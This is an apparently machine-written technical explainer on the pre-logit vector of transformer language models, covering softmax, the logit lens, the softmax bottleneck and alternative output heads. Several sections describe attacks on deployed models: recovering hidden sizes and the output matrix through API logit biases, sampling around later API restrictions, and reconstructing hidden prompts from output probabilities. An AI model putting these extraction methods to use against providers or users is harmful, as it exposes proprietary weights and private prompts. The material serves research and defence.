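# The pre-logit vector of transformer language models: what it encodes and what happens when it is changed

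## What is the pre-logit vector, and how does it become a next-token prediction?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Chatbots and coding agents use these models to write one token at a time. The model computes the probabilities, a sampling routine picks a token and appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text.

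The pre-logit vector, written *h*, is a single list of a few thousand numbers that the model computes from the whole text just before it produces the next-token probabilities. The last step has no other input that varies with the text, so the prompt can affect the next token only through *h*.

### One prediction step

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the standard route. The model first swaps each token for its embedding, a vector that it learned in training and keeps in a table with one row per vocabulary token. These vectors then go through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which mixes in information from earlier positions in the text, and an MLP part, a small feedforward network that works on one position at a time. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there:

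*x*′ = *x* + Attention(*x* and the vectors at earlier positions)

*x*″ = *x*′ + MLP(*x*′)

The running sum at each position is the residual stream. It starts as the embedding and ends as the embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks. Modern models rescale a copy of the vector before passing it to each part, but they don't rescale the sum itself until the end of the stack.

Some of the newest open models depart from plain addition. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters, carries four parallel residual streams with learned mixing between them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* that a typical attention or MLP part in this model effectively uses about two of the four. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses Attention Residuals, which replace the plain sum with a learned weighted sum over the outputs of earlier layers (*Depth Memory*, 2026). These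 designs change how the model computes the final state, but the last step is the same and still takes one vector per position.

After the last block, a final normalization turns the residual stream into *h*. One common version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned offset. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries; Alibaba's open Qwen3 models use it, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Both versions remove the overall length of the incoming vector, so doubling every entry of the residual stream would not change the result. The normalization still affects how confident the model's predictions are.

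The model then multiplies *h* by the unembedding matrix *W*, also called the output head or LM head, which has one row for each vocabulary token. The dot product of a token's row with *h* is that token's logit, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. (A few models add a fixed bias per token.) The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

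*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The last step is to choose a token from the distribution. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, but more often the decoder draws one at random. Two optional settings adjust the distribution before the draw. Temperature divides all the logits before the softmax, which sharpens or flattens the distribution, and a top-p cutoff keeps only the most probable tokens up to a total probability of *p*. Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3* lists a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 for its single-step benchmark tasks.

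When the model processes the next token, its attention layers use states from inside the blocks, which are all computed before *h*, and never use *h* itself. In a standard transformer, the pre-logit vector at one position can therefore affect later text only through the token sampled from it.

### Typical sizes

The vector has far fewer dimensions than there are tokens to score. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026) collects the output-head dimensions of 23 model families. The first three rows below come from that paper and the last from the Kimi K3 model card.

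| Model | Numbers in *h* | Rows in *W* | Rows per number in *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2,560 | 262,144 | 102 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 2,560 | 248,320 | 97 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2,880 | 201,088 | 70 |
| Kimi K3 | 7,168 | about 160,000 | 22 |

The number of rows in *W* can slightly exceed the true number of tokens because it includes reserved and padding entries. Row counts have grown quickly, from 32,000 in Meta's Llama 2 in 2023 to 202,048 in Llama 4 two years later. As a result, *W* can make up a large share of a small model. In Qwen3.5 4B it has 636 million weights, about 16% of the model's nominal size, and the model uses all of them for every token it generates. Some models save space by using one matrix for both the embeddings and the unembedding. Qwen3-4B does this, but Qwen3-8B uses separate matrices.

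The model also cannot produce most conceivable sets of scores, because it computes a few hundred thousand scores from only a few thousand numbers.

### A model small enough to work by hand

Suppose a model has a two-number pre-logit vector and a vocabulary of four words. After the final normalization, the vector is *h* = (2, 1).

| Token | Row of *W* | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
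| cat | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.244 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.090 |
| the | (1, 1) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.662 |
| ran | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0.14 | 0.004 |

Greedy decoding picks "the". Random sampling picks "the" about two times in three and "cat" about one time in four. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95 keeps "the", "cat" and "dog" and drops "ran", because "the" and "cat" have a combined probability of only 0.906 and adding "dog" brings the total to at least 0.95.

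Adding 10 to every logit gives 12, 11, 13 and 8. This multiplies each exponential, and therefore their total, by exp(10). The factor cancels when each exponential is divided by the total, so the four probabilities don't change. A logit therefore has meaning only relative to the other logits. The difference between two logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. The logit for "cat" is 1 higher than the logit for "dog", so "cat" is exp(1), or about 2.7, times as probable.

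*W* can also change without changing the probabilities. Subtracting (1, 0) from all four rows gives (0, 0), (−1, 1), (0, 1) and (−2, 0). The logits become 0, −1, 1 and −4, each lower by 2, and the probabilities stay the same. Kadav and colleagues state the general rule that subtracting any one vector *a* from every row lowers every logit by the dot product of *a* and *h*, which softmax cancels. An observer who sees only the probabilities therefore cannot tell which of these matrices the model has.

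Kadav and colleagues applied the rule to storing *W* in 4-bit numbers, which saves memory traffic but introduces rounding errors. Matrices that are equivalent at full precision round differently, so the choice between them affects the model's predictions. On Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the simplest rounding method produced predictions with a KL divergence of 1.23 from the originals (KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are equal). Subtracting four times the average row from every row before rounding reduced the divergence to 0.35.

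Gemma 4 is an exception because it passes its logits through a soft cap, a smooth function that keeps them between −30 and 30, before the softmax. The cap would barely change the toy logits. But if 100 were added to all of them first, the capped values would fall between 29.91 and 29.94, and each of the four words would get about a quarter of the probability. In such models, adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged only if it is done after the cap, and *Wh* is the input to the cap rather than the final score.

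### Names for the vector and its neighbours

The literature has no settled name for *h*. Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, call it the "pre-logit" and describe it as the output of the "penultimate layer". They count the multiplication by *W* as the last layer and everything that feeds into it as the penultimate one. They add in a footnote that RE-Control, an earlier method by Kong and colleagues, calls the same vector the "logit", which most people would take to mean the output scores. *SLOT* (2025), a method that fits a small correction for each prompt, calls it "final hidden features", and many other papers call it the "last hidden state".

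Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, instead use "penultimate layer" to mean the next-to-last block. A vector added at that block's output still passes through the attention and MLP of the last block before it reaches the logits. Sinii and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-Math-7B such a vector works largely through that MLP. A reader who takes "penultimate" in Kanai and colleagues' sense would attribute to *h* an effect that depends on computation that comes before it.

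The "last layer" of Sinii and colleagues is closer to *h* but still not *h*, because they add their vector to the residual stream as it leaves the final block, before the final normalization. SLOT adds its vector δ after the normalization, right before the output head, so the logits become *W*(*h* + δ). Kanai and colleagues add random perturbations at the same point.

In the toy model, the effect of adding a vector depends on whether it is added before or after the final normalization. Suppose that normalization is RMSNorm, with learned weights that give every output the same length as (2, 1). Then a residual stream of (4, 2) gives *h* = (2, 1), and so does one of (40, 20). Adding (0, 1) after the normalization produces (2, 2) in both cases. Adding it before produces about (1.79, 1.34) in the first case and (1.98, 1.04) in the second, where the added vector is much smaller relative to the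 residual stream. Published formulas often don't make this order clear. Sinii and colleagues, for example, write the output as the unembedding applied directly to the final hidden state and mention the normalization only in passing.

### Tools for reading and changing hidden states

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It takes the residual stream at an earlier block, applies the final normalization and *W* as if the computation were over, and displays the resulting probabilities. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) expresses this as a formula equivalent to setting the outputs of all the remaining blocks to zero. A lens reading is therefore not a forecast of the output. If an earlier state in the toy model normalizes to (−1, 2), the lens gives "dog" a probability of 0.56, although later blocks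 make "the" the most probable token. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that information the model relies on in later blocks may never appear among the lens's top tokens. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) similarly notes that a legible state is evidence about what the state represents, but that finding out whether the model uses it requires an intervention.

The logit lens also fails on some models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, Belrose and colleagues found that for more than half the layers its top prediction was often the input token. To fix this, they developed the tuned lens, which passes the earlier state through a learned linear map and offset, one pair for each layer, before applying the logit lens. They train each map so that the decoded probabilities come as close as possible to the model's final ones. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) instead trains some tuned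 lenses on the true next-token probabilities of an artificial process, and warns that a map fitted this way may reveal structure that the model doesn't use.

At *h* itself the logit lens has nothing left to skip. What it displays there is the model's actual output.

A linear probe detects a property other than the next token, such as whether a text is in the past tense. It consists of a weight vector and an offset, which a researcher fits on labelled examples so that the dot product with a hidden state indicates the property. Each row of *W* has the same form, as a detector for "this token comes next", but the model learned that row and depends on it. The model may not use what a probe detects. Belrose and colleagues point to earlier work in which probes relied on spurious features that had no bearing on the model's performance. A probe's high accuracy therefore shows only that the information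 can be extracted from the hidden state.

A steering vector is a vector of the same width as the hidden state that an experimenter adds to that state while the model runs, usually at every position and without changing the model's weights. Some researchers compute steering vectors from pairs of contrasting texts. Sinii and colleagues start from zero and train theirs by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. SLOT fits a new one to every prompt. When the experimenter adds a vector *u* to *h* itself, no later block transforms it, so each logit changes by the corresponding entry of *Wu*.

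Two questions remain. How much can an observer read from *h* about the text so far and the text to come? And how much can an experimenter change by editing it, when the only step left is choosing a single token?

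## How much of the vector can be recovered from the output probabilities, and which predictions can it not express?

An observer who knows the unembedding matrix *W* and sees the probability of every next token can usually calculate the pre-logit vector *h*. Without knowing *W*, the observer can still recover each *h* multiplied by an unknown matrix that is the same for every *h*. Both results hold because *h* has far fewer entries than the list of logits. This difference in size also limits which predictions the model can express, and experiments from 2026 indicate that it slows training.

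### Calculating *h* from the probabilities

Let *d* be the number of entries in *h*. Multiplying *W* by *h* means multiplying each column of *W* by the matching entry of *h* and adding up the results:

*Wh* = *h*₁ × column 1 + *h*₂ × column 2 + … (one term for each of the *d* columns)

The columns of *W* stay the same for every text, and only the *d* multipliers vary. The logits therefore lie in a space of at most *d* dimensions, even though there is one logit for every token in the vocabulary. The space has exactly *d* dimensions if *W* has full rank, meaning no column is a linear combination of the others. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) proved this in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* and showed that a similar limit applies to the probabilities.

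In the toy model of the previous section, the two columns of *W* are (1, 0, 1, −1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), with entries for "cat", "dog", "the" and "ran" in that order. For any input text, the logit of "the" is therefore the sum of the logits of "cat" and "dog", and the logit of "ran" is minus the logit of "cat".

A token's log-probability is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax total, which cancels in the difference between any two tokens. Two subtractions are enough to find *h*:

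log *p*(cat) − log *p*(ran) = *h*₁ − (−*h*₁) = 2*h*₁ = 4, so *h*₁ = 2

log *p*(dog) − log *p*(cat) = *h*₂ − *h*₁ = −1, so *h*₂ = 1

The calculation doesn't use the probability of "the", but its result also determines that probability. The inputs must be precise, because the rounded values 0.244 and 0.004 from the earlier table give an inaccurate *h*₁ of 2.06.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, give the general argument. They pick one token as a reference and subtract its log-probability from that of every other token, an operation called the additive log-ratio transform. For token *i*, the result is the dot product of *h* with the difference between two rows of *W*:

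log *p*ᵢ − log *p*(reference) = (row *i* − reference row) · *h*

Taking *d* tokens gives *d* such equations, which can be written as *r* = *Ah*, where *r* is the list of log-ratios and *A* is a square matrix whose rows are differences between rows of *W*. If *A* is invertible, then *h* = *A*⁻¹*r*. Someone who doesn't know *W* can't compute *A*⁻¹, but still has *r*, which contains the same information as *h* because it is *h* multiplied by a fixed invertible matrix.

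Recovering all of *h* from the output probabilities requires the differences between rows of *W* to span all *d* dimensions, which is a stronger condition than full rank. Suppose the second column of the toy matrix were (1, 1, 1, 1). *W* would still have full rank, but *h*₂ would add the same amount to all four logits, and the softmax would cancel it.

Nazir and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. The first *d* tokens in the vocabulary worked less well than a random set of *d* + 100, probably because some of the first rows were close to linear combinations of others, which makes *A* almost impossible to invert. They estimated that around 4,600 log-probabilities are enough for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, which has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens. They used the compressed vectors to reconstruct hidden prompts, which the next section covers.

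In Gemma 4, the log-ratios are differences between soft-capped logits, so an observer has to undo the cap before the equations become linear in *h*.

### Models with the same probabilities

Two models can assign identical probabilities to every next token after every text and still have different pre-logit vectors. In the example below, when the first model's vector is (*h*₁, *h*₂), the second model's is (*h*₁ + *h*₂, *h*₂), so the second has (3, 1) where the first has (2, 1).

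| Token | Row of *W*, first model | Row of *W*, second model | Logit in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 2 |
| dog | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| the | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 3 |
| ran | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) | −2 |

Roeder and colleagues proved in 2021 that a linear map of this kind is the only possible difference, provided a "diversity condition" holds. The condition requires that the vectors *h* for all possible texts span *d* dimensions, and that the differences between rows of *W* do too. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) restates the condition and extends the theorem.

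The proof uses the same equations. Let *k* be the second model's pre-logit vector, also with *d* entries, and let *B* be its matrix of row differences. Equal probabilities mean equal log-ratios, so *Ah* = *Bk* for every text. The diversity condition lets us choose tokens for which *A* is invertible, which gives *h* = *A*⁻¹*Bk*. The matrix *A*⁻¹*B* doesn't depend on the text, so it converts every *k* into the corresponding *h*. It must be invertible, because otherwise the vectors *h* would span fewer than *d* dimensions.

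If a linear probe can read some property from *h* in the first model, another probe can therefore read it equally well from *k* in the second. But lengths and angles can differ between the two models. For example, the rows for "cat" and "dog" are at right angles in the first model and at 135 degrees in the second. So a model's predictions alone don't determine the cosine similarity between two of its pre-logit vectors, or between two rows of *W*.

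The conclusion can fail if the diversity condition is not met. Marconato and colleagues give a three-dimensional example in which *h* varies only in its first two entries, with the third always zero, and the rows of *W* differ from each other only in their first and third entries. The second entry of *h* then changes from text to text without affecting the probabilities, and the third column of *W* is always multiplied by zero, so only the first entry of *h* affects the probabilities.

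Marconato and colleagues call the number of dimensions that matter in this sense the model's "effective complexity", which is 1 here. They prove that models with the same probabilities have the same effective complexity, even if their vectors have different lengths. A linear map relates the parts of the vectors that affect the predictions, but the other parts can be completely different. A probe that reads a property from the unused second entry might therefore fail on another model with the same probabilities.

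The theorem also requires the probabilities to match exactly, which two separately trained models would hardly ever do. It gives no bound on how different the vectors can be when the probabilities are only close. Suppose the second column of the toy matrix were (0, 0.001, 0.001, 0). Changing *h*₂ from 1 to 101 would then move two logits by only 0.1. Two models could therefore make nearly the same predictions with very different vectors, and a later section shows that real models do have directions in which changing the vector barely changes the logits. We have to measure how similar two trained models' vectors are, because we can't deduce it from this theorem.

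### Measuring closed models from outside

Anyone who has a model's weights can read *h* directly. For closed models, available only through a company's programming interface (API), researchers can use the low-rank theorem to find *d*. They collect the log-probabilities for many prompts. Each new list adds a dimension to the collection until it reaches the most the model can produce, and every list after that is a combination of earlier ones. Rounding errors blur this transition, so researchers compute the collection's singular values, which measure how far it extends in each independent direction, and look for the point where they drop almost to zero.

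Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested the method on six open models. For five of them, including LLaMA 65B, the largest at 8,192, the count was within one of the true vector size. For GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768 because, they found, the model's vectors effectively use only 757 dimensions. The method measures what Marconato and colleagues call effective complexity, which usually equals *d* or comes very close.

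Commercial APIs did not return every token's probability, but in early 2024 some returned the top five and let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token that was already most likely. Subtracting the bias gave four log-ratios per query.

With OpenAI's permission, they applied this to five of its models. They found sizes of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for one or two dollars each. OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were exactly right but asked them not to publish those of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models. They also recovered all of *W* for ada and babbage, up to an unknown *d*-by-*d* matrix, for $4 and $12 respectively.

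Finlayson and colleagues independently collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. The researchers guessed that the vector's true size was 4,096, because model sizes are often powers of two and corrupted outputs can only inflate the count. The second reason is sound, but the first is weak, since babbage-002 has a size of 1,536 and OpenAI's later gpt-oss-20b has a size of 2,880, neither of which is a power of two. The measurement supports only an upper limit of about 4,650.

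The space of possible outputs can also help identify which model produced an output. In the 2024 paper, an output from one training checkpoint of the small open model Pythia-70M fitted that checkpoint's space but not the spaces of the checkpoints just before and after it. If the outputs of a company's model change but the space stays the same, *W* has probably not changed, and the cause may be a new hidden prompt or an update to other parts of the model.

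OpenAI and Google restricted their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that most providers now reveal only the log-probability of the generated token and no longer let users bias the logits. Ellis and colleagues get around these limits by sampling the same prompts repeatedly. Their prompts are strange mixtures of scripts and symbols, after which many tokens are about equally likely, and they set the temperature to 2 to flatten the probabilities further. Once enough tokens have appeared for enough of the prompts, they can fill in a table of log-probabilities and estimate its number of dimensions.

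*d* can still be measured under the restrictions, but much less accurately and at far greater expense. On 32 open models, the estimates were off by 23% on average. Four were exactly right and 12 were within 10%, helped somewhat by rounding every estimate to a multiple of 128. The largest runs used about 800 billion prompt tokens per model, which would cost $800,000 at $1 per million. The method needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the older attack to get within 30% of the true size.

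Recovering *h* for one particular prompt is even harder under these conditions. The observer has to keep sampling until about *d* + 1 different tokens have appeared, which can take many samples because a handful of tokens usually have most of the probability after an ordinary sentence.

### The ellipse

The final normalization restricts the outputs further. RMSNorm gives every vector the same length, so the vectors lie on a sphere. The learned weights then stretch the sphere, and *W* stretches and rotates it again, so the logits lie on a high-dimensional ellipse. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, note that this holds for virtually all widely used language models, because they normalize before the last step.

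In the toy model, every *h* has the same length as (2, 1), so *h*₁² + *h*₂² = 5. An observer who finds that *h*₁ = 2 therefore knows that *h*₂ is 1 or −1. Plotting the logit of "cat" against that of "the" over many texts would trace an ellipse. The fixed length also limits how confident the model can be, so no direction of *h* gives "the" a probability above about 0.70. Real models can raise this limit by learning larger weights.

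The ellipse identifies a model more securely than the flat space that contains it. Finlayson and colleagues simulated forgery by adjusting outputs from each of Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss to fit the flat spaces of the others. They then reversed the stretching and measured how far each result was from the sphere. The result for the model that had produced the output was always closest, by several orders of magnitude. The test even distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint before it.

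A forger without the weights would have to work out the ellipse from about *d*²/2 outputs, compared with *d* for the flat space. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, collecting enough outputs would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and more than $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. Fitting the ellipse would then take time proportional to *d*⁶, which Finlayson and colleagues extrapolate to thousands of years for a typical model with 70 billion parameters. They fitted the ellipse for a model with a million parameters and *d* = 64. They haven't proved that a faster method is impossible, so they call the signature forgery-resistant rather than unforgeable.

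### Predictions that no *h* can produce

A distribution over four tokens has three independent log-ratios, but the toy model has only two numbers with which to set them. One relation between the probabilities therefore always holds. The logits of "cat" and "ran" differ by 2*h*₁ and those of "the" and "dog" differ by *h*₁, so

*p*(cat) / *p*(ran) = (*p*(the) / *p*(dog))²

The model cannot give "the" a probability of 0.4 and the other three words 0.2 each, because the left side would be 1 and the right side 4. Training the earlier blocks would not help, because it can only change *h*.

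Yang and colleagues described the general problem, known as the softmax bottleneck, in 2018. The true log-probabilities of a language can be arranged in a table with one row for every context and one column for every token. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) restates the 2018 result that a model can match this table exactly only if the table's rank, its number of independent dimensions, is at most *d* + 1. The extra dimension comes from the number that the softmax subtracts from every logit.

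A model can still rank the right token first. In the toy model, *h* = (2, −1) ranks "cat" first, (−1, 2) "dog", (2, 1) "the" and (−2, −1) "ran". Godey and Artzi prove that two dimensions are enough to do this for a vocabulary of any size, and that the top token's probability can also be as close to the correct value as desired.

A simple construction shows why. Place the rows of *W* at different points on a circle around the origin. If *h* points towards one of them, that token has the highest logit. Lengthening *h* moves the token's probability from an equal share towards 1, passing through every value in between. (A normalized *h* has a fixed length, but a third entry that *W* ignores can absorb part of it.)

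The construction depends on where the rows are. If a fifth token had the row (0.25, 0.5), the average of the other four, its logit would always be the average of theirs, so it could never come first. Godey and Artzi cite 2022 work by Grivas and colleagues, which found that real language models rarely have such tokens.

Getting several likely tokens right at once is harder. Suppose a text could continue only with "cat" or "dog". "Cat" scores higher than "the" only if *h*₂ is negative, and "dog" does only if *h*₁ is negative. But if *h*₁ is negative, "ran" scores higher than "cat", so the toy model can never make "cat" and "dog" its top two. Chang and McCallum argued in 2022 that real models have a similar difficulty when the plausible next words have very different rows.

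A vector with thousands of dimensions can express many more predictions than a small one. According to Godey and Artzi, a 2026 paper by Basri and Jacobs extends the result about the top token to more complex distributions that keep only the most likely tokens. This is relevant to top-p sampling, which discards the unlikely tokens anyway. The limit on what a model can express seems to affect mostly the probabilities of tokens that a decoder would rarely pick.

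### What the bottleneck does to training

Godey and Artzi argue that the more serious damage happens during training. After each prediction, the training procedure computes a gradient, which shows how the error would change if each logit changed slightly. The gradient for a token is its predicted probability, minus 1 if that token came next. If the toy model's text continues with "cat", the gradient is (−0.756, 0.090, 0.662, 0.004). The ideal correction goes in the opposite direction, raising the logit for "cat" a lot and lowering the logit for "the" almost as much.

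The earlier blocks can only change the logits through *h*, that is, by adding combinations of the two columns of *W*. The closest they can get to the gradient is (−0.190, 0.471, 0.281, 0.190). A correction along this line still raises "cat", but it lowers "dog" more than "the", although "dog" was barely at fault. The reachable part is 61% as long as the full gradient and the unreachable part 80% as long. (The two are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to the whole, not their lengths.)

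In trained GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models, Godey and Artzi found that the unreachable part had 95% to 99% of the gradient's length. Because the two parts are at right angles, the reachable part still has about 14% to 31% of that length. It is also noisier than the original gradient, with more of its length on unlikely tokens. A relatively small number of dimensions holds 50% to 70% of the signal, so a better-chosen set of directions could keep more, but the trained matrices don't line up with those dimensions.

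To measure the effect on learning, Godey and Artzi trained eight models with the same transformer blocks, about 2 billion parameters and a 4,096-number output vector. Before computing the logits, each model passed this vector through a layer with a different width, from 32 to 4,096. Each model trained on about 11 billion tokens. The widest reached the narrowest's final loss after only 700 million tokens, about 16 times faster. Even the models with widths of 2,048 and 4,096 differed by 0.55 points in average benchmark score.

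A narrower layer also restricts what a model can express, so this experiment can't separate the two problems. To separate them, Godey and Artzi invented SpamLang, a language in which every text is a single repeated symbol. A transformer with the right weights can predict it almost perfectly, whatever the size of its vocabulary. They trained models with 576-number vectors and vocabularies of 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. Learning became harder as the vocabulary grew, and with the largest vocabularies, no learning rate they tried worked properly.

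SpamLang rules out a lack of expressive power as the explanation, but some of the difficulty may come from having fewer examples of each symbol with larger vocabularies. The total amount of text was fixed, so each symbol appeared about 40,000 times with the smallest vocabulary and about 300 times with the largest.

### Alternative output heads

Yang and colleagues' remedy was to mix the outputs of several softmaxes, which lets a model express more distributions. Godey and Artzi show that this doesn't remove the gradient problem, because any function of a vector of *d* numbers can pass back at most *d* dimensions of gradient. They also tried to repair the standard head, for example by pushing *W* towards orthogonal columns or penalizing badly aligned updates, but every attempt slowed training.

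*MultiHashFormer* (Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras, 2026) replaces the single choice among all tokens with several smaller choices. Each token gets a code of, for example, four numbers, which the model predicts one after another. Xue and colleagues calculate that this raises the limit on the rank well above *d*. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a MultiHashFormer with about 3 billion parameters scored 37.3%, compared with 28.6% for a standard model.

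That comparison may be unreliable because the new model had twice as many embedding parameters, each model was trained only once, and the standard 3-billion-parameter model did worse than the standard 1-billion-parameter one. A fairer comparison, at 1 billion parameters with equal embedding sizes, still shows a gain, from the standard model's 30.4% to 35.8%. Xue and colleagues credit the higher rank limit, but they ran no experiment that isolates it from the other changes.

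The evidence is stronger for the method in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026). About 60% of the tokens in a popular training dataset have already appeared earlier in the same context, so the method adds a second head that can copy them. This head uses two learned matrices to compare the current *h* with the vectors at earlier positions, and assigns each position a probability. Adding up the probabilities of positions that hold the same token gives a distribution over tokens, which the model mixes with the usual one. A special entry in the vocabulary controls how much weight the copy distribution gets.

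They trained models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. At the largest size, the copying models reached the standard models' final loss 1.25 times faster with full attention, and twice as fast when attention covered only the last 256 tokens. Their average score on seven benchmarks was 0.4 to 0.9 points higher. After further training on instructions, they scored 1.2 to 5.1 points higher on math, coding and instruction-following tests. The extra head added about 3% to the computation.

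Several checks link these gains to the gradient. In a 135-million-parameter model, the standard head lost more than 99% of the gradient's length, while the copying head kept up to 85% at early positions, where it had few positions to choose from. When Godey and Artzi stopped the copying head's gradient from reaching the rest of the network, most of the benefit disappeared. Models that predict single bytes, with a vocabulary of 257 and a longer *h*, did not benefit. The copying models also solved SpamLang with 512,000 symbols, where standard ones reached 34% accuracy, but this result is less informative because SpamLang requires only copying.

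The copying head only helps with tokens that are already in the context, and nobody has reported results above 1.7 billion parameters. It also makes the output a mixture of two distributions, so the output's log-ratios no longer give linear equations for *h* the way they do in standard models. Because the head uses the vectors from earlier positions, *h* at one position can affect later predictions directly, rather than only through the sampled token as in standard models.

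## What does the vector reveal about the prompt, its meaning and the text to come?

In a standard transformer, the pre-logit vector *h* is used only to compute next-token probabilities. Yet researchers have reconstructed prompts from it, and in some tests about a quarter of the reconstructions matched the prompt word for word. This is possible because *h* determines a probability for every token in the vocabulary, including the many thousands that a decoder will almost never pick. Those small probabilities also depend on the prompt, so they carry information about it.

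However, middle layers usually do better than the final layer on tests of meaning and at predicting later tokens, apparently because the last blocks convert the state into a form suited to predicting the next token.

### Information in the unlikely tokens

Suppose that after one prompt a model gives "the" a probability of 0.9, "cat" 0.0999 and "ran" 0.0001. After another prompt it gives them 0.9, 0.09999 and 0.00001. Someone who saw only sampled tokens would need tens of thousands of samples to notice the difference. The KL divergence is only about 0.0001, because it weights each token's change by the token's probability. But the log-ratio of "ran" to "the" has fallen by 2.3, as it would if a likely token had become ten times less likely. Recovering *h* from the output depends on these log-ratios, so a change in a rare token is as useful as the same change in a common one.

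Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, looked for such traces in 100 Wikipedia passages. They replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym and compared the model's next-token probabilities at later positions. The KL divergence between the two versions faded almost to zero with distance from the swapped word. The number of differing bits in the stored probabilities did not fade, so the swap still affected tokens with very low probability. A bit count doesn't distinguish large changes from small ones, so this test shows only that a trace remains. Morris and colleagues then trained a second model to test whether the words could be recovered from the trace.

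### Reconstructing the prompt

The "inverter" was T5-base, a pretrained text-to-text model with 222 million parameters. It received the probabilities that Llama 2 7B assigned to all 32,000 tokens at a single position, cut into 42 pieces so that T5 could process them like a sequence of words. From these it had to write the prompt, up to 64 tokens long. Its training data came from a collection of 2.33 million instructions.

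On held-out instructions from the same collection, the inverter reproduced 26.6% of prompts exactly for the base model and 23.4% for the chat version. Its token F1, which combines the share of its tokens that were right with the share of the prompt's tokens it recovered, was about 78 out of 100 for the base model and 76 for the chat version. Another inverter, which was given a sampled text response instead of the probabilities, never reproduced a prompt exactly and had an F1 of 65.

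The errors suggest that the topic and sentence structure are easier to recover than names. A question about whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year *Of Mice and Men* appeared was reconstructed as one about J. D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. "What are the rules of a sit-and-go poker tournament?" became a question about Texas hold'em tournaments.

Morris and colleagues also hid parts of the distribution from the inverter. The most likely tokens were the most useful, but reconstruction stayed poor until nearly all of the probabilities were restored. They correctly concluded that the unlikely tokens contain significant information, but the need for almost the whole list was a weakness of this inverter, which had never trained on incomplete lists. Llama 2 7B's vector has 4,096 numbers, so about that many suitable log-probabilities would have been enough.

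For this model, Nazir and colleagues can compute their compressed vectors from the probabilities of only about 4,200 random tokens, nearly all of which are unlikely at any given position. From a single position, their inverter reproduced 27.0% of the instructions exactly for the base model and 24.3% for the chat model, which is as good as the results from all 32,000 probabilities. This is the best evidence that the unlikely tokens alone can reveal the prompt.

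The compression also made it practical to give the inverter vectors from several steps of the target model's output. The table shows the percentage of prompts that the inverter reproduced exactly. The inverters in the last two columns were trained on 16 steps and tested on 16 or 32.

| Target model | Prompts | 1 step | 16 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Instructions | 27.0 | 44.7 | 51.2 |
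| Llama 2 7B | Code requests | 9.1 | 34.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | Anthropic HH | 4.1 | 27.8 | 35.4 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Instructions | 24.3 | 40.5 | 45.4 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Code requests | 3.2 | 23.4 | 56.7 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Anthropic HH | 1.5 | 6.6 | 9.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Instructions | – | 30.2 | 32.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Code requests | – | 12.1 | 21.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Anthropic HH | – | 4.9 | 5.1 |

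Only the first set resembles the inverter's training data. The code requests come from a separate dataset, and Anthropic HH contains human-written prompts for testing helpfulness and harmlessness. Training on 32 steps and testing on 64 raised the results for Llama 2 Chat further, to 51.1%, 60.5% and 13.0%.

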